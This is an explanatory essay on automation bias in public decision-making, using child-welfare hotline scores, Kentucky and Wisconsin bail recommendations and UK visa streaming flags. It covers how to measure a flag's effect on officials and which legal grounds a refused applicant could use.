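Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that a child would be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score was at least 18, the case received a "mandatory screen-in" label. A worker could still decline to investigate, but needed a supervisor's approval. Croydon's officials needed similar approval to grant a red application.

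A software fault then caused the county to show workers some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used this fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) to examine whether workers followed incorrect scores. They compared the scores workers saw with those the model should have produced.

The tool changed what workers did. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, although the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they did not always follow the label, investigating 66% of the cases that carried it and 57% of the cases that carried it by mistake.

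Call workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the call workers had evidently noticed something that the displayed score did not reflect.

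The 57% figure is harder to interpret because most of the scoring errors were small. Many of the wrongly labelled families may therefore have had correct scores just below 18, and workers might have investigated many of them anyway. To know how many investigations the mistaken label caused, we would need to know how workers would have treated the same families without it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also found much less evidence that workers corrected scores that were too high, with a clear difference only in the highest range. This finding matters more for someone like Dina, the dressmaker whose missing £5,000 led to her "complex" label. The hotline results are more encouraging about officials' ability to spot problems the software missed than about their ability to clear people it wrongly flagged.

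De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still look up the underlying records, which often contained the correct information, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of hotline screening, reports that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. This doesn't prove that the newer workers were too dependent, since they may have had less knowledge of their own to add. But if experience protects against bad scores, an agency with high staff turnover will gradually lose that protection.

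### Hiding the score at random

A randomised trial can show more directly whether a score changes decisions. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a trial in which child-protection workers saw risk scores for a randomly chosen group of households but not for the others. The rest of the process was nearly identical, so any systematic difference between the two groups of decisions should come from access to the scores.

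In an early report of the results, workers who could see the scores were, surprisingly, less likely to investigate families with high predicted risk and more likely to investigate families with low predicted risk than when they could not see them. The scores affected decisions, but workers did not simply follow them. Workers may have treated the score as covering a family's history and given more attention to what the caller had said. A count of how often officials agree with a score could miss this kind of dependence entirely.

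Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of what caseworkers said about scores and found that they tended to disregard scores in the middle of the range. Caseworkers rarely changed a decision to match a score, partely because they thought the tool didn't account for context. The researchers found no principled resistance to algorithms, so these workers seem to have objected more to the limits of the tool's information about a case than to its use. A visa label such as "complex" has no middle range for an official to disregard, so it may influence decisions more than a score of 11 out of 20.

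For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials about such tools and found that most combined the tool's output with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deference was rare. Interviews may understate deference, however, because few people would describe themselves as deferring to a computer.

### What a recommendation adds

When setting bail, a Kentucky judge speaks with a court employee by telephone for a few minutes. In early 2011, that employee could tell the judge whether a checklist rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

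*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used high-risk defendants as a comparison group because the law introduced no recommendation for them. Relative to that group, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Some of this rise may have occurred because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright therefore examined defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk, and estimated that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions there by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 16%.

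This is strong evidence that a suggested action can influence an official beyond the effect of the risk information it is based on. A visa label could have the same effect if officials read it as a recommendation, regardless of the guidance.

Albright's explanation involves blame. In a simplified form of her model, a judge demands money bail if

$$P_d c_d < P_m c_m$$

where $P_d$ is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail and $c_d$ is the cost to the judge if it does. $P_m$ is the chance that a released defendant is rearrested or misses court, and $c_m$ is the blame the judge would then face. Suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping someone in jail, at a cost of 3 to the judge. The expected cost is 1.5. If release carries a 20% chance of trouble and a cost of 10, its expected cost is 2, so the judge demands money. Now suppose the recommendation lets the judge share the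 blame, and the cost of trouble falls to 7. The expected cost of release falls to 1.4, and the judge releases the defendant despite still believing that the chance of trouble is 20%.

A risk flag could have the opposite effect on a visa official, by increasing the blame for a grant that goes wrong. A mistaken refusal is less likely to cause the official trouble, because someone who never travels cannot overstay. The official might therefore refuse a flagged applicant without believing the flag. Albright's main results concern lenient recommendations, and she offers only anecdotes about harsh ones. She also cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool. That setting is closer to visa work, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not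 have caused the whole fall.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their compliance returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This fits the explanation based on blame, since an approaching election gives a judge no new information about the defendant.

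### Who benefits from an override

Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, examined 383,080 initial bail decisions for male defendants and found that judges under the Kentucky law were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for white ones. Differences in risk level did not explain the gap.

Part of the gap arose because judges in counties with larger white populations followed the new default more often. This can produce a statewide racial disparity even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, so it is not necessarily selective adherence. For moderate-risk defendants, however, a gap remained after Albright accounted for charges, criminal history, and which judge decided the case in which month. She calls this suggestive evidence that judges may interpret the same risk level differently depending on the defendant's race.

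In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) gave fictional cases to 340 American judges, varying whether the defendant was relatively rich or poor and whether the judge received a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the richer defendant and more likely to imprison the poorer one. Fictional cases have weaknesses, but unrecorded differences between real defendants could not have influenced these judges.

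The hotline study found no similar pattern. After the Allegheny tool was introduced, investigation rates for the highest-risk cases rose for both Black and white children, and slightly more for white children. So selective adherence is a real possibility, but a score and a stereotype don't always produce it. Selective adherence also works through overrides, which people often treat as a sign of healthy independence. An office whose officials override a third of all flags may still be unfair if they rarely override flags on applicants from certain countries.

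### What makes dependence more likely

Officials' trust in a tool depends partly on the mistakes they see it make. De-Arteaga and colleagues report, in their review of earlier research, that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat a mistake. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials may also defer more as they get used to a system that performs well. Visa officials seldom find out whether a refused applicant would have gone home, so they could go on trusting a flag for years even if it is wrong about these applicants.

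Workload probably increases dependence too, though the evidence is less direct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely more on decision aids. Much of the automation-bias research they review was done in cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control. Kentucky judges decided bail in a few minutes and still overrode many recommendations, so time pressure alone is not enough to make officials follow them.

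Whether officials follow a flag may depend on whether agreeing with it is quicker than overriding it. A Kentucky judge could override the recommendation with two words, whereas overriding a colour rating in Croydon took longer than agreeing with it. In Allegheny, workers declined to investigate about a third of the cases with mandatory labels, even though they needed approval to do so. But the county introduced the score, the label and the approval rule together, so we can't tell from the study how many more cases workers would have declined without the rule.

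De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment which found that being answerable for a decision can reduce automation bias. That is a reason for managers to make officials explain every decision, not only those that override a flag.

Perhaps the clearest difference between the hotline workers and the Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit claims is how hard it was to check the score. Neither group received an explanation of it, but the hotline workers had a caller's account and a family's records that they knew how to read, so they could form their own view of the risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether an explanation would have made the workers less careful by discouraging them from opening the original records. An explanation is more useful if it directs the official to a particular document than if it only makes the score sound convincing.

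### From a questionnaire to a daily queue

The Dutch experiments probably underestimate how much officials depend on flags in visa work. Participants made one decision, with no other cases waiting, and the researchers placed the conflicting evidence next to the score. Dina's official would have to find the missing £5,000 in her documents before seeing any conflict. Even an official who would always reject a flag that the evidence clearly contradicted may stop reading before finding that evidence.

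Other differences could have the opposite effect. Most participants in the first two studies were not professional officials, and an experienced visa officer may know why the software flags harmless cases. Officials who see hundreds of flags a week may also learn to ignore them. Evidence from Kentucky gives some support for this. The Intercept (2020) reported a 13-point rise in releases without money bail in the months after judges had to use risk assessments, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite research by Stevenson showing that the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, the median Kentucky judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

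Field studies avoid the artificial setting, but their officials also differ from visa staff. An elected judge has much more independence than a junior civil servant with a daily benchmark. A hotline worker who wrongly ignores a warning may leave a child in danger, and the agency has limited resources for investigating families. These studies also concern scores and short recommendations. Results about numerical scores may not apply when an official reads a language model's summary of a file, because the summary may leave out the evidence that would have shown it to be wrong.

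### More than they should?

Officials can also follow a tool too little. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those overrides were no better than random. If the only aim is to predict misconduct, these judges should have followed the algorithm more often.

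The law may require an official to consider Dina's own evidence. If so, the official cannot skip her bank statements just because the flag is right more often than colleagues are. An official who reads all the evidence and thinks carefully may have acted lawfully even if their prediction is worse than the software's.

A court therefore has no good reason to presume automation bias whenever software has flagged a case. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on judges who resisted a risk tool, criticises the tendency to assume without evidence that people rely on such tools uncritically. Most of the officials in these studies did not follow the tools uncritically. But a court cannot rule out excessive dependence merely because a human made the decision. Kentucky's judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a brief reason, yet it still changed some of their decisions.

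An effect of that size would be very hard to see in one file. Suppose officials would refuse 45 of every 100 applicants like Dina without a flag and 51 with one, and that the flag never leads them to grant a visa they would otherwise have refused. The flag would have caused six of the 51 refusals, even though an official read every file and was free to grant the visa. If Dina had to show that the flag probably made the difference in her case, these figures would count against her, because 45 of the 51 would have been refused anyway.

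## How can excessive dependence be told apart from an accurate flag?

Croydon's officials refused 51% of visit applications rated red. If officials who never saw the rating would have refused the same share, because those applications were weaker, the rating did not affect the refusal rate. If they would have refused only 30%, the rating accounts for the other 21 percentage points. The table Bolt received would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

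To choose between these explanations, we need the refusal rate for the same kind of application with the colour hidden. The effect of a flag is

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{flag shown}) - P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{flag hidden})$$

for comparable cases. It is zero in the first story and 21 points in the second. The 48-point gap between red and green applications does not estimate it, because red and green applicants may really differ.

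Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, use a similar measure for university admissions. The measure is how much a decision shifts when an official sees a more favourable score for the same person. Researchers can calculate it without knowing the right decision, which is useful when people disagree about what that is.

Their experiment also shows how misleading a table like Croydon's can be. They trained two models of about equal accuracy on slightly different years of one American university's admission decisions. The models gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of 19,545 applicants, and the researchers chose at random which score admissions officers would see. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but showing the higher of two conflicting scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage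 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.65 points. The scores tracked decisions mostly because the models had learned the qualities that officers already looked for.

This doesn't prove that the score had no influence. Only about 4% of the applicants with conflicting scores got in, so an effect of about 1.1 percentage points, the top of the margin of error, would have raised their chances by more than a quarter. The two scores usually differed by only one or two steps, and the university did not use them to send anyone to a different queue.

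The effect is also an average, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If a flag makes officials refuse 10 people they would have admitted and admit 10 they would have refused, the measured effect is zero, although 20 decisions depended on the flag. The measured effect is therefore the minimum extent to which decisions depended on the flag.

### A trial with 400 red applications

Suppose Croydon had taken 400 red applications and picked 200 at random for officials to decide with the colour showing. For the other 200, officials would see everything except the colour. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Officials refuse 102 applications with the colour showing (51%) and 86 with it hidden (43%), so the estimated effect is 8 points. Its 95% margin is

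$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{200} + \frac{0.43 \times 0.57}{200}} \approx 0.098$$

or about 10 points either way. The result fits an effect of zero, and it also fits an effect of 18 points, which would mean that the colour caused about a third of the refusals in the first group.

A larger trial would narrow this range. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 8 points at the usual 5% significance level, the office would need about 610 applications in each group, or 1,220 in total. Croydon received 6,421 red visit applications in two months, so it could have collected that many in about eight working days.

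A real trial had results similar to those of this invented one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in some cases and not in others. When the tool recommended cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation (149 of 344) and in 52% after seeing it (173 of 335). The difference is about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7.5.

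When the tool recommended release without a deposit, seeing that advice reduced the use of cash bail from 15% to 11%. Cash bail rose in the other cases, so the judge's overall rate barely changed, from 25% without the advice to 26% with it. Someone who looked only at the totals would have thought that the tool had no effect. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, reports little overall impact. An office testing a colour rating should therefore measure the effect of each colour separately.

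### Hiding the flag properly

Deleting a file's colour from the screen may not hide it from officials. An official could still infer a red rating from the queue the file arrived in, the time allowed for it, or a note that someone had telephoned the employer. The office would have to mix red and green files in one queue and allow the same time for each. It would also have to record the hidden colour where officials can't see it, so that analysts can later compare red files whose colour was hidden with red files whose colour was shown.

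An office that does not want to withhold flags from live cases can try blind re-decision, in which officials decide closed cases again without seeing the flag. Nobody loses a visa through the experiment. A proper test also needs a second group of officials who can see the flag, because officials often disagree about the same file even without one. Suppose the blind group re-decides 100 refusals of red-flagged applications and grants 20. If the second group grants 14 of the same 100, hiding the flag accounts for only about six of the blind group's grants. The sample also needs some original grants, because decisions in a sample of refusals can only change in the applicant's favour.

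Croydon's files were poorly suited to this. Bolt asked for 160 of them before visiting, and the Home Office could not find 21. In 47 of the Croydon applications his inspectors examined, officials had kept no documents. Someone would also have to remove mentions of the flag's colour from officials' notes.

Officials who re-decide closed cases also know that nobody will blame them for admitting the wrong person. If fear of blame is the main reason they follow flags, as Albright's work on bail judges suggests it might be, blind re-decision will underestimate the effect.

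### The label and the checks it triggers

A red rating in Croydon led to extra checks as well as a colour on the screen, so the 8-point effect could come entirely from checks that found real problems. The office could test this by randomly dividing red applications into four groups, with or without the label and with or without the extra checks. Someone other than the deciding official would carry out the checks and add the results to the file in neutral wording. The table gives invented refusal rates.

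| | No extra checks | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| Colour hidden | 43% | 47% |
| Colour shown | 46% | 51% |

The checks raise refusals by 4 points when the colour is hidden and by 5 when it is shown. Showing the colour raises refusals by 3 points without the checks and by 4 with them. So the colour accounts for somewhat less than half of the total increase, and the checks account for the rest.

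Measuring these smaller effects takes far more cases. The average effect of the colour is now 3.5 points, and the office would need about 6,400 red applications for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is almost exactly the number Croydon received in January and February 2017. In the table, the colour also seems to matter more when officials have the results of extra checks to interpret, but the office could not in practice confirm a one-point difference of that kind, because it would need over 300,000 applications.

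The same design works for other parts of the package. For example, an office could vary whether a grant needs a manager's approval while leaving the colour visible to everyone.

### Officials change as they use a flag

Most trials of this kind randomise cases, so the same official sees the flag on one file and not on the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that this can change the behaviour under study. In Wisconsin, one judge received the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might largely ignore advice that is missing half the time, but follow it much more often if it came with every case.

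*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows how far off such a trial can be. In a simplified version of one of its models, an official refuses 43% of red applications without the flag. Seeing a flag for the first time adds 4 percentage points, and long use adds up to 8 more, so an official who always sees the flag ends up refusing 55%. In a trial that shows the flag half the time, the official develops only about half of the habit and refuses 51% of red applications when the flag is shown. The trial therefore measures an effect of 8 points, while the effect in normal use is 12.

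The half-and-half trial can instead exaggerate the effect if officials who see a flag on every file grow tired of it and stop paying attention. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

They propose randomising officials instead. Some would always see the flag, some would never see it, and others would gain or lose it partway through. Comparing officials who have just gained the flag with those who have never had it measures its immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with those who have just gained it measures the added effect of habit. The trial should also examine officials who have just lost the flag, because they may have learned from it. After two years of seeing applicants of one nationality flagged red, an official may be suspicious of them even when no colour is shown. A trial that only hid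 the colour from Croydon's experienced staff would have missed this influence.

Randomising officials requires more of them, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. With 61 cases per official and a fairly modest similarity (an intraclass correlation of 0.02), the office would need about 22 officials in each group, rather than the ten it would need if each official's decisions were unrelated. A small visa office may not have that many.

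### Were the extra refusals wrong?

An 8-point effect does not show that officials made mistakes. The colour might have prompted them to spot a forged letter they would otherwise have missed. To judge whether the extra refusals correctly predicted overstaying, we would need to know what those applicants would have done in Britain, which we can't observe because they were refused visas. This is the selective labels problem, which *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes as having to evaluate a decision system with data that the same system produced.

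If officials refuse 51 of 100 red applicants, and three of the 49 they admit overstay, the true overstay rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 3% to 54%. It is 3% if none of the refused applicants would have overstayed, and 54% if all of them would have. *An inspection of exit checks* explains that the Home Office keeps carriers' data on passengers entering and leaving the country. These records cannot narrow the range because they don't show what refused applicants would have done.

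A randomised trial avoids part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 red applications, and the office follows up everyone it admits.

| | Flag hidden | Flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 430 | 510 |
| Admitted and left on time | 540 | 465 |
| Admitted and overstayed | 30 | 25 |

The office assigned the flag at random, so about the same number of people in each group would leave on time if admitted. Officials admitted 75 fewer of these people when the flag was visible, so they must have refused about 75 more. By the same reasoning, they refused about five more people who would have overstayed. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove the general result. We can't tell which refused applicants would have left on time, but we can estimate how many more of them officials refused because of the flag.

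Here, the flag improves decisions only if preventing one overstay is worth more than 15 unnecessary refusals. Because overstaying is rare, the figure of five has a margin of error of about 14 either way, and an office would need a much larger trial to estimate it well. The method also assumes that the flag affects applicants only through the decision. In Wisconsin, seeing the recommendations changed some of the judge's decisions but did not significantly change the share that were wrong.

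A decision based on a wrong prediction may still be lawful, though. An official may lawfully refuse Dina if her evidence is poor, even if she would have gone home. Testing how officials respond to evidence that contradicts the flag can help show whether it has displaced their own judgement.

An office could test for excessive dependence with mock files in which an odd bank payment either has a convincing explanation or has none. Suppose that, with the risk rating hidden, the explanation cuts refusals from 60% to 20%, but with a red rating showing, it cuts them only from 65% to 50%. If officials gave the explanation the same weight in both versions, measured on the logistic scale that many risk models use, refusals of the red files would fall to about 24%. An accurate flag might justify more suspicion at the start, but it is hard to see why it would justify giving so little weight to a good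 explanation. This test is probably as close as an experiment can get to the legal question, although officials may read a mock file more carefully than a real one.

### When refusals become data

The feedback loop that JCWI alleged in the streaming tool's list of nationalities can also build a useless flag into a statistical model. Suppose 100 applicants are flagged and 100 are not, and ten people in each group would overstay. Without flags, officials would refuse 20 in each group. The flag leads them to refuse another 30 flagged applicants.

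If an analyst treats the refusals as bad outcomes and fits a logistic regression to them, the attribute behind the flag gets a weight of

$$\ln\frac{50}{50} - \ln\frac{20}{80} \approx 1.39$$

when the correct weight for predicting overstays is zero. Testing the new model on next year's refusals would seem to confirm it, as long as officials still see the flag. The better they obey it, the more accurate it looks.

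Croydon's tool could have had this problem, because the Home Office updated it with feedback from the officials who used it. The Home Office's data on breaches of visa conditions would have helped, but only for people it had admitted. The models that Lee and colleagues built were also trained on an institution's own past decisions. This need not create a strong feedback loop if the scores barely influence officers.

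An office can weaken the feedback loop by having officials decide a random sample of flagged cases without seeing the flags, and updating the tool only with results from that sample. It should also count overstays or proven forgeries instead of refusals. Officials' ordinary prejudices would still affect who gets in and therefore whose behaviour the office can observe.

### Tests without a trial

An office's rules sometimes create something close to an experiment. Dina's trip cost 12% of her recorded income, and the limit was 10%. For applicants who, like her, passed exactly two of the other three tests, cost alone determined the label. An analyst could compare those applicants whose trips cost just under 10% of their income with those whose trips cost just over 10%. The two groups can afford their trips almost equally well, so if officials refused 20% of the first group and 27% of the second,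 the 7-point difference would be an estimate of the flag's effect.

This threshold comparison assumes that applicants do not arrange to fall on one side of the line. If visa agents learned about the 10% rule, they would quote trips at 9.9%, and people with good agents may differ from everyone else. The comparison also assumes that only the thing being tested changes at the line. In Dina's office, the queue and the official's grade change along with the label, so the jump reflects the combined effect of all three.

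Albright faced the same problem in Kentucky, where several things changed at the boundary between moderate and high risk. She measured the jump there before and after the law introduced recommendations, and attributed the increase in the jump to the law. She used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation did not change, to estimate that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. This let her separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of added attention to risk levels.

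Even a clean threshold comparison covers only people near the threshold. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes this limit and adds that analysts may need a record of past scores, which agencies do not always keep. Some tools have no suitable threshold. In an example in *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021), a small decision tree with three end points produces only three scores, so few applicants are usefully close to the threshold. Croydon's tool, which used yes/no questions, would probably have been hard to test this way.

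Accidental mistakes offer another way to tell excessive dependence from an accurate flag. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that miscalculated sentencing recommendations changed the sentences judges imposed. Croydon may have had a similar case when the temporary deletion of one question turned some green applications amber. An analyst could compare those applications with similar ones from the week before, if the office recorded when the question was deleted.

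The comparison works only if the mistakes are unrelated to the strength of the case. They may be related if clerks make more errors with messy applications, which officials would refuse more often anyway. The official may also rely on the same wrong data as the tool. If Dina's official reads £15,000 in the income field and refuses her because the trip looks too expensive, the typing error caused the refusal whether or not the official noticed the flag. This was less of a problem in the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, because the hotline workers could check the original records.

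A sudden change to the software can serve the same purpose. US immigration authorities, for example, removed release recommendations from their detention tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that supervisors then became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice, so part of the tool's influence came through managers. This method works only if nothing else changed at the same time. The Home Office's withdrawal of the streaming tool in August 2020 would be a poor test because the pandemic had changed who was applying.

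Override rates are much easier to calculate but much less informative. In Wisconsin, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases where the judge did not see it and 76% of cases where the judge could. An auditor who knew only the 76% figure might suspect heavy dependence, although most of that agreement would have happened anyway. A high override rate is also weak evidence that officials are judging independently. In the 400-case trial, officials override almost half of the red ratings they see, yet the colour still adds 8 points to the refusal rate.

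Time per case shows whether an official could have considered the evidence. Someone who refuses a 40-page file 90 seconds after opening it has not read it, but the refusal may still be lawful if a compulsory document was missing. A file that stays open for 20 minutes may not have been read either, because the official may have been away from their desk. Daily averages are even less precise. Croydon's officials averaged 76 visit decisions a day in June 2016 and 34 in September, but the mix of applications had also changed. A log of which documents each official opened would be more useful, especially if it showed that they routinely skipped bank statements in red files but opened them in amber ones.

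Differences between officials are informative if the office assigns files at random. Suppose one official refuses 40% of red applications and another refuses 60%. The stricter official may be following the flag or may want stronger evidence from everyone. If all officials depended on the flag equally, comparing them would show no difference. The gap can still help estimate what refused applicants would have done if admitted. Say each official receives 1,000 red files. The lenient official admits 600 people, 30 of whom overstay, and the strict one admits 400, 16 of whom overstay. The extra 200 admissions then led to 14 overstays, so about 93% of the people whom only the strict official would have refused were likely to go home. This assumes that the strict official refuses everyone the lenient one would, which is rarely quite true.

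Appeal results are an imperfect measure of wrong refusals because they depend on who appeals. Suppose officials refuse 1,000 flagged applicants and 100 unflagged ones. If 100 of the flagged applicants appeal and 40 win, while 20 of the unflagged applicants appeal and 8 win, the success rate is 40% in both groups. But appeals have overturned 4% of all the flagged refusals and 8% of the unflagged ones. Applicants may also win with documents that the original official never had, so a successful appeal does not necessarily show that the official misjudged the evidence.

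Most visitors cannot appeal a refusal. Vine (2014), an earlier chief inspector, examined visa refusals in Paris under a separate duty to monitor refusals that carry no right of appeal. An inspector who picks refusals at random avoids the bias of studying only those that people chose to appeal, but would also have to record the flag on each file to learn anything about officials' dependence on it.

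### What a claimant can test

A claimant can do very little of this alone. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) point out in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making* that people affected by government algorithms often lack access to the inputs, outputs and training data, and lack the money and expertise to analyse them. The table lists the records each test needs and how much of the test an outsider could do.

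| Test | Records needed | From outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with the flag hidden | Hidden flag, random assignment, decision | No |
| Blind re-decision | Complete files with the flag removed, original decisions | Only for clients' own files |
| Threshold comparison | Exact inputs, scores, cut-off on the day, decisions | Only with case-level data |
| Accidental wrong scores | Displayed and correct scores, dates of faults | Only with case-level data |
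| Sudden software change | Dates of changes, decisions before and after | Sometimes, from published totals |
| Override rates | Flag and decision for every case | Yes, if the agency releases totals |
| Time per case | Times of opening and deciding, documents viewed | No |
| Differences between officials | Coded identity of each official, how files were allocated | No |
| Reversals on appeal | Flag, appeal and result for every refusal | Partly, if appeals exist |

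Lawyers can pool their clients' refusal letters and look for identical paragraphs or for evidence that officials ignored. This may reveal careless decisions, but the lawyers mostly see people who were refused, and they don't know how many others with the same flag got visas. According to Maxwell and Tomlinson, police in South Wales made a related mistake when they checked their facial recognition system for bias, because they examined only its alerts when they should also have considered everyone it had scanned.

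A campaign group with some money could run a small experiment. It could hire retired visa officials, give them real files with the clients' consent, and print "high risk" on a random half of the copies. If they refused more of the labelled files, that would show that the label can influence people with the right training, but not that it had influenced the officials in Croydon, who had different targets, managers and habits.

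The stronger tests need the agency's cooperation, and sometimes the agency has not kept the necessary records. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, by ICIBI, the inspectorate that Bolt led, reported that the Home Office had not systematically compared decision quality before and after it merged visa offices. The department had failed to record much of the relevant data or had recorded it inconsistently. Bolt also could not directly compare decisions by colour at Croydon and Istanbul, because the Home Office gave him the two offices' figures in different formats.

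## What do common-law courts ask when an applicant says the official followed the software?

English law has no separate ground of judicial review for automation bias. If Dina, the dressmaker, thinks an official refused her visa because of the "complex" label, she has to use grounds that judges developed for reviewing ministers and councils before anyone scored visa applications. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest several that might apply, each requiring her to prove something different. Canadian visa applicants have tried similar arguments in court, with more success against officers' written reasons than against the software.

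### What Dina would have to prove

The most obvious ground is fettering of discretion, where an official unlawfully follows a fixed rule or someone else's view when the law requires the official's own judgement. Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, a 1970 case about a company that wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to release such land only if the agriculture minister did not object. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. An official who refuses every application with a red rating hands the decision to software in much the same way.

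Dina would have to prove that the official treated the flag as settling the matter. Proof that the official saw the flag, or became more suspicious because of it, would not be enough. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, the House of Lords allowed officials to follow a general policy as long as they would still listen to someone with something new to say. Croydon's overall figures would not help her much, because officials granted nearly half of the red visit applications. She would need evidence about the official who decided her case, such as an email, a note or a long unbroken run of refusals.

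It is usually easier to prove that an official ignored a relevant consideration. The claimant must show that the official left something out, and that either the law required the official to consider it or it was so obviously important that no reasonable official would have ignored it. The test for a visit visa includes whether Dina can cover her costs, so her £5,000 of investment income is probably a relevant consideration. If the official wrote that she could not afford the trip on £15,000 a year, the refusal letter would be strong evidence that the official ignored that income. But judges let officials decide how much weight to give the evidence. If the official wrote that the investment income was too irregular to rely on, this argument would probably fail, even if the flag led the official to that conclusion.

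Relying on an irrelevant consideration is a separate error. To establish it, Dina would have to prove that the official used something that had no proper place in the decision. The "complex" label looks irrelevant to whether she will go home, because the Home Office says it exists to match files with officials of the right grade. The information behind some other flags is harder to classify. If 6% of applicants who match a profile later claim asylum, an official might argue that this is slightly relevant to the risk. Nationality is more clearly irrelevant, at least under the streaming tool, because the minister's authorisation did not let officials count it against an applicant when deciding the application.

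Proving that the official used the label is harder. Some British officials wrote in their notes that they had taken the routing into account. The Home Office's explanation is that these notes only recorded the official's grade, and a court would probably accept that unless something else in the file contradicted it.

Kazim and Tomlinson add that an official who uses a flag out of context may make a mistake of fact. They cite *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a 2004 asylum case in which the Court of Appeal held that a claimant must normally show four things: that there was a mistake about an existing fact, that uncontentious evidence can establish the truth, that the claimant did not cause the mistake, and that it played a material part in the reasoning. Dina can show that her recorded income was wrong and that a clerk was responsible. But the official refused her over irregular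 payments, so the mistake may have affected only who handled her application. To show that it played a part in the refusal, she would have to show that the label did, which again raises the question of whether the official depended on the label.

The other ground they suggest is inadequate inquiry. Under *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, a 1976 case about a council's schools, a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. An official who refused Dina because of the flag and never opened her bank statements would breach that duty. It would be harder to argue that the official should have telephoned her customers, because applicants must supply their own evidence and courts let officials choose how far to inquire unless no reasonable official would have stopped where they did.

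Even a claimant who proves one of these errors may not get a new decision. Under the Senior Courts Act 1981, the court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. In the earlier example, 45 of the 51 refusals, or about 88%, would have happened without the flag, and the Home Office might argue that this meets the test. Dina could reply that a group average reveals little about her own bank statements. The Home Office would also need figures on how officials decide without the flag, and producing them would give other claimants evidence they usually lack.

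### A mistake in the letter or a habit in the office

Kazim and Tomlinson distinguish claims in which the error is visible, such as the missing £5,000, from claims about an official's dependence on the software. For the second kind, they expect harmful automation bias to be a subtle practice that develops over time in one official or a group, and they think the evidence could become highly technical.

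This distinction is about what the claimant has to prove, not how serious the problem is. An official who habitually relies on the flag could send one applicant a careless refusal letter and another a careful one, and only the first would have an easy claim. Even if she wins, the habit might not change. A court that quashes her refusal because the official ignored £5,000 has not ruled on the flag, so the office can keep using it and the next official can refuse her again in a more careful letter.

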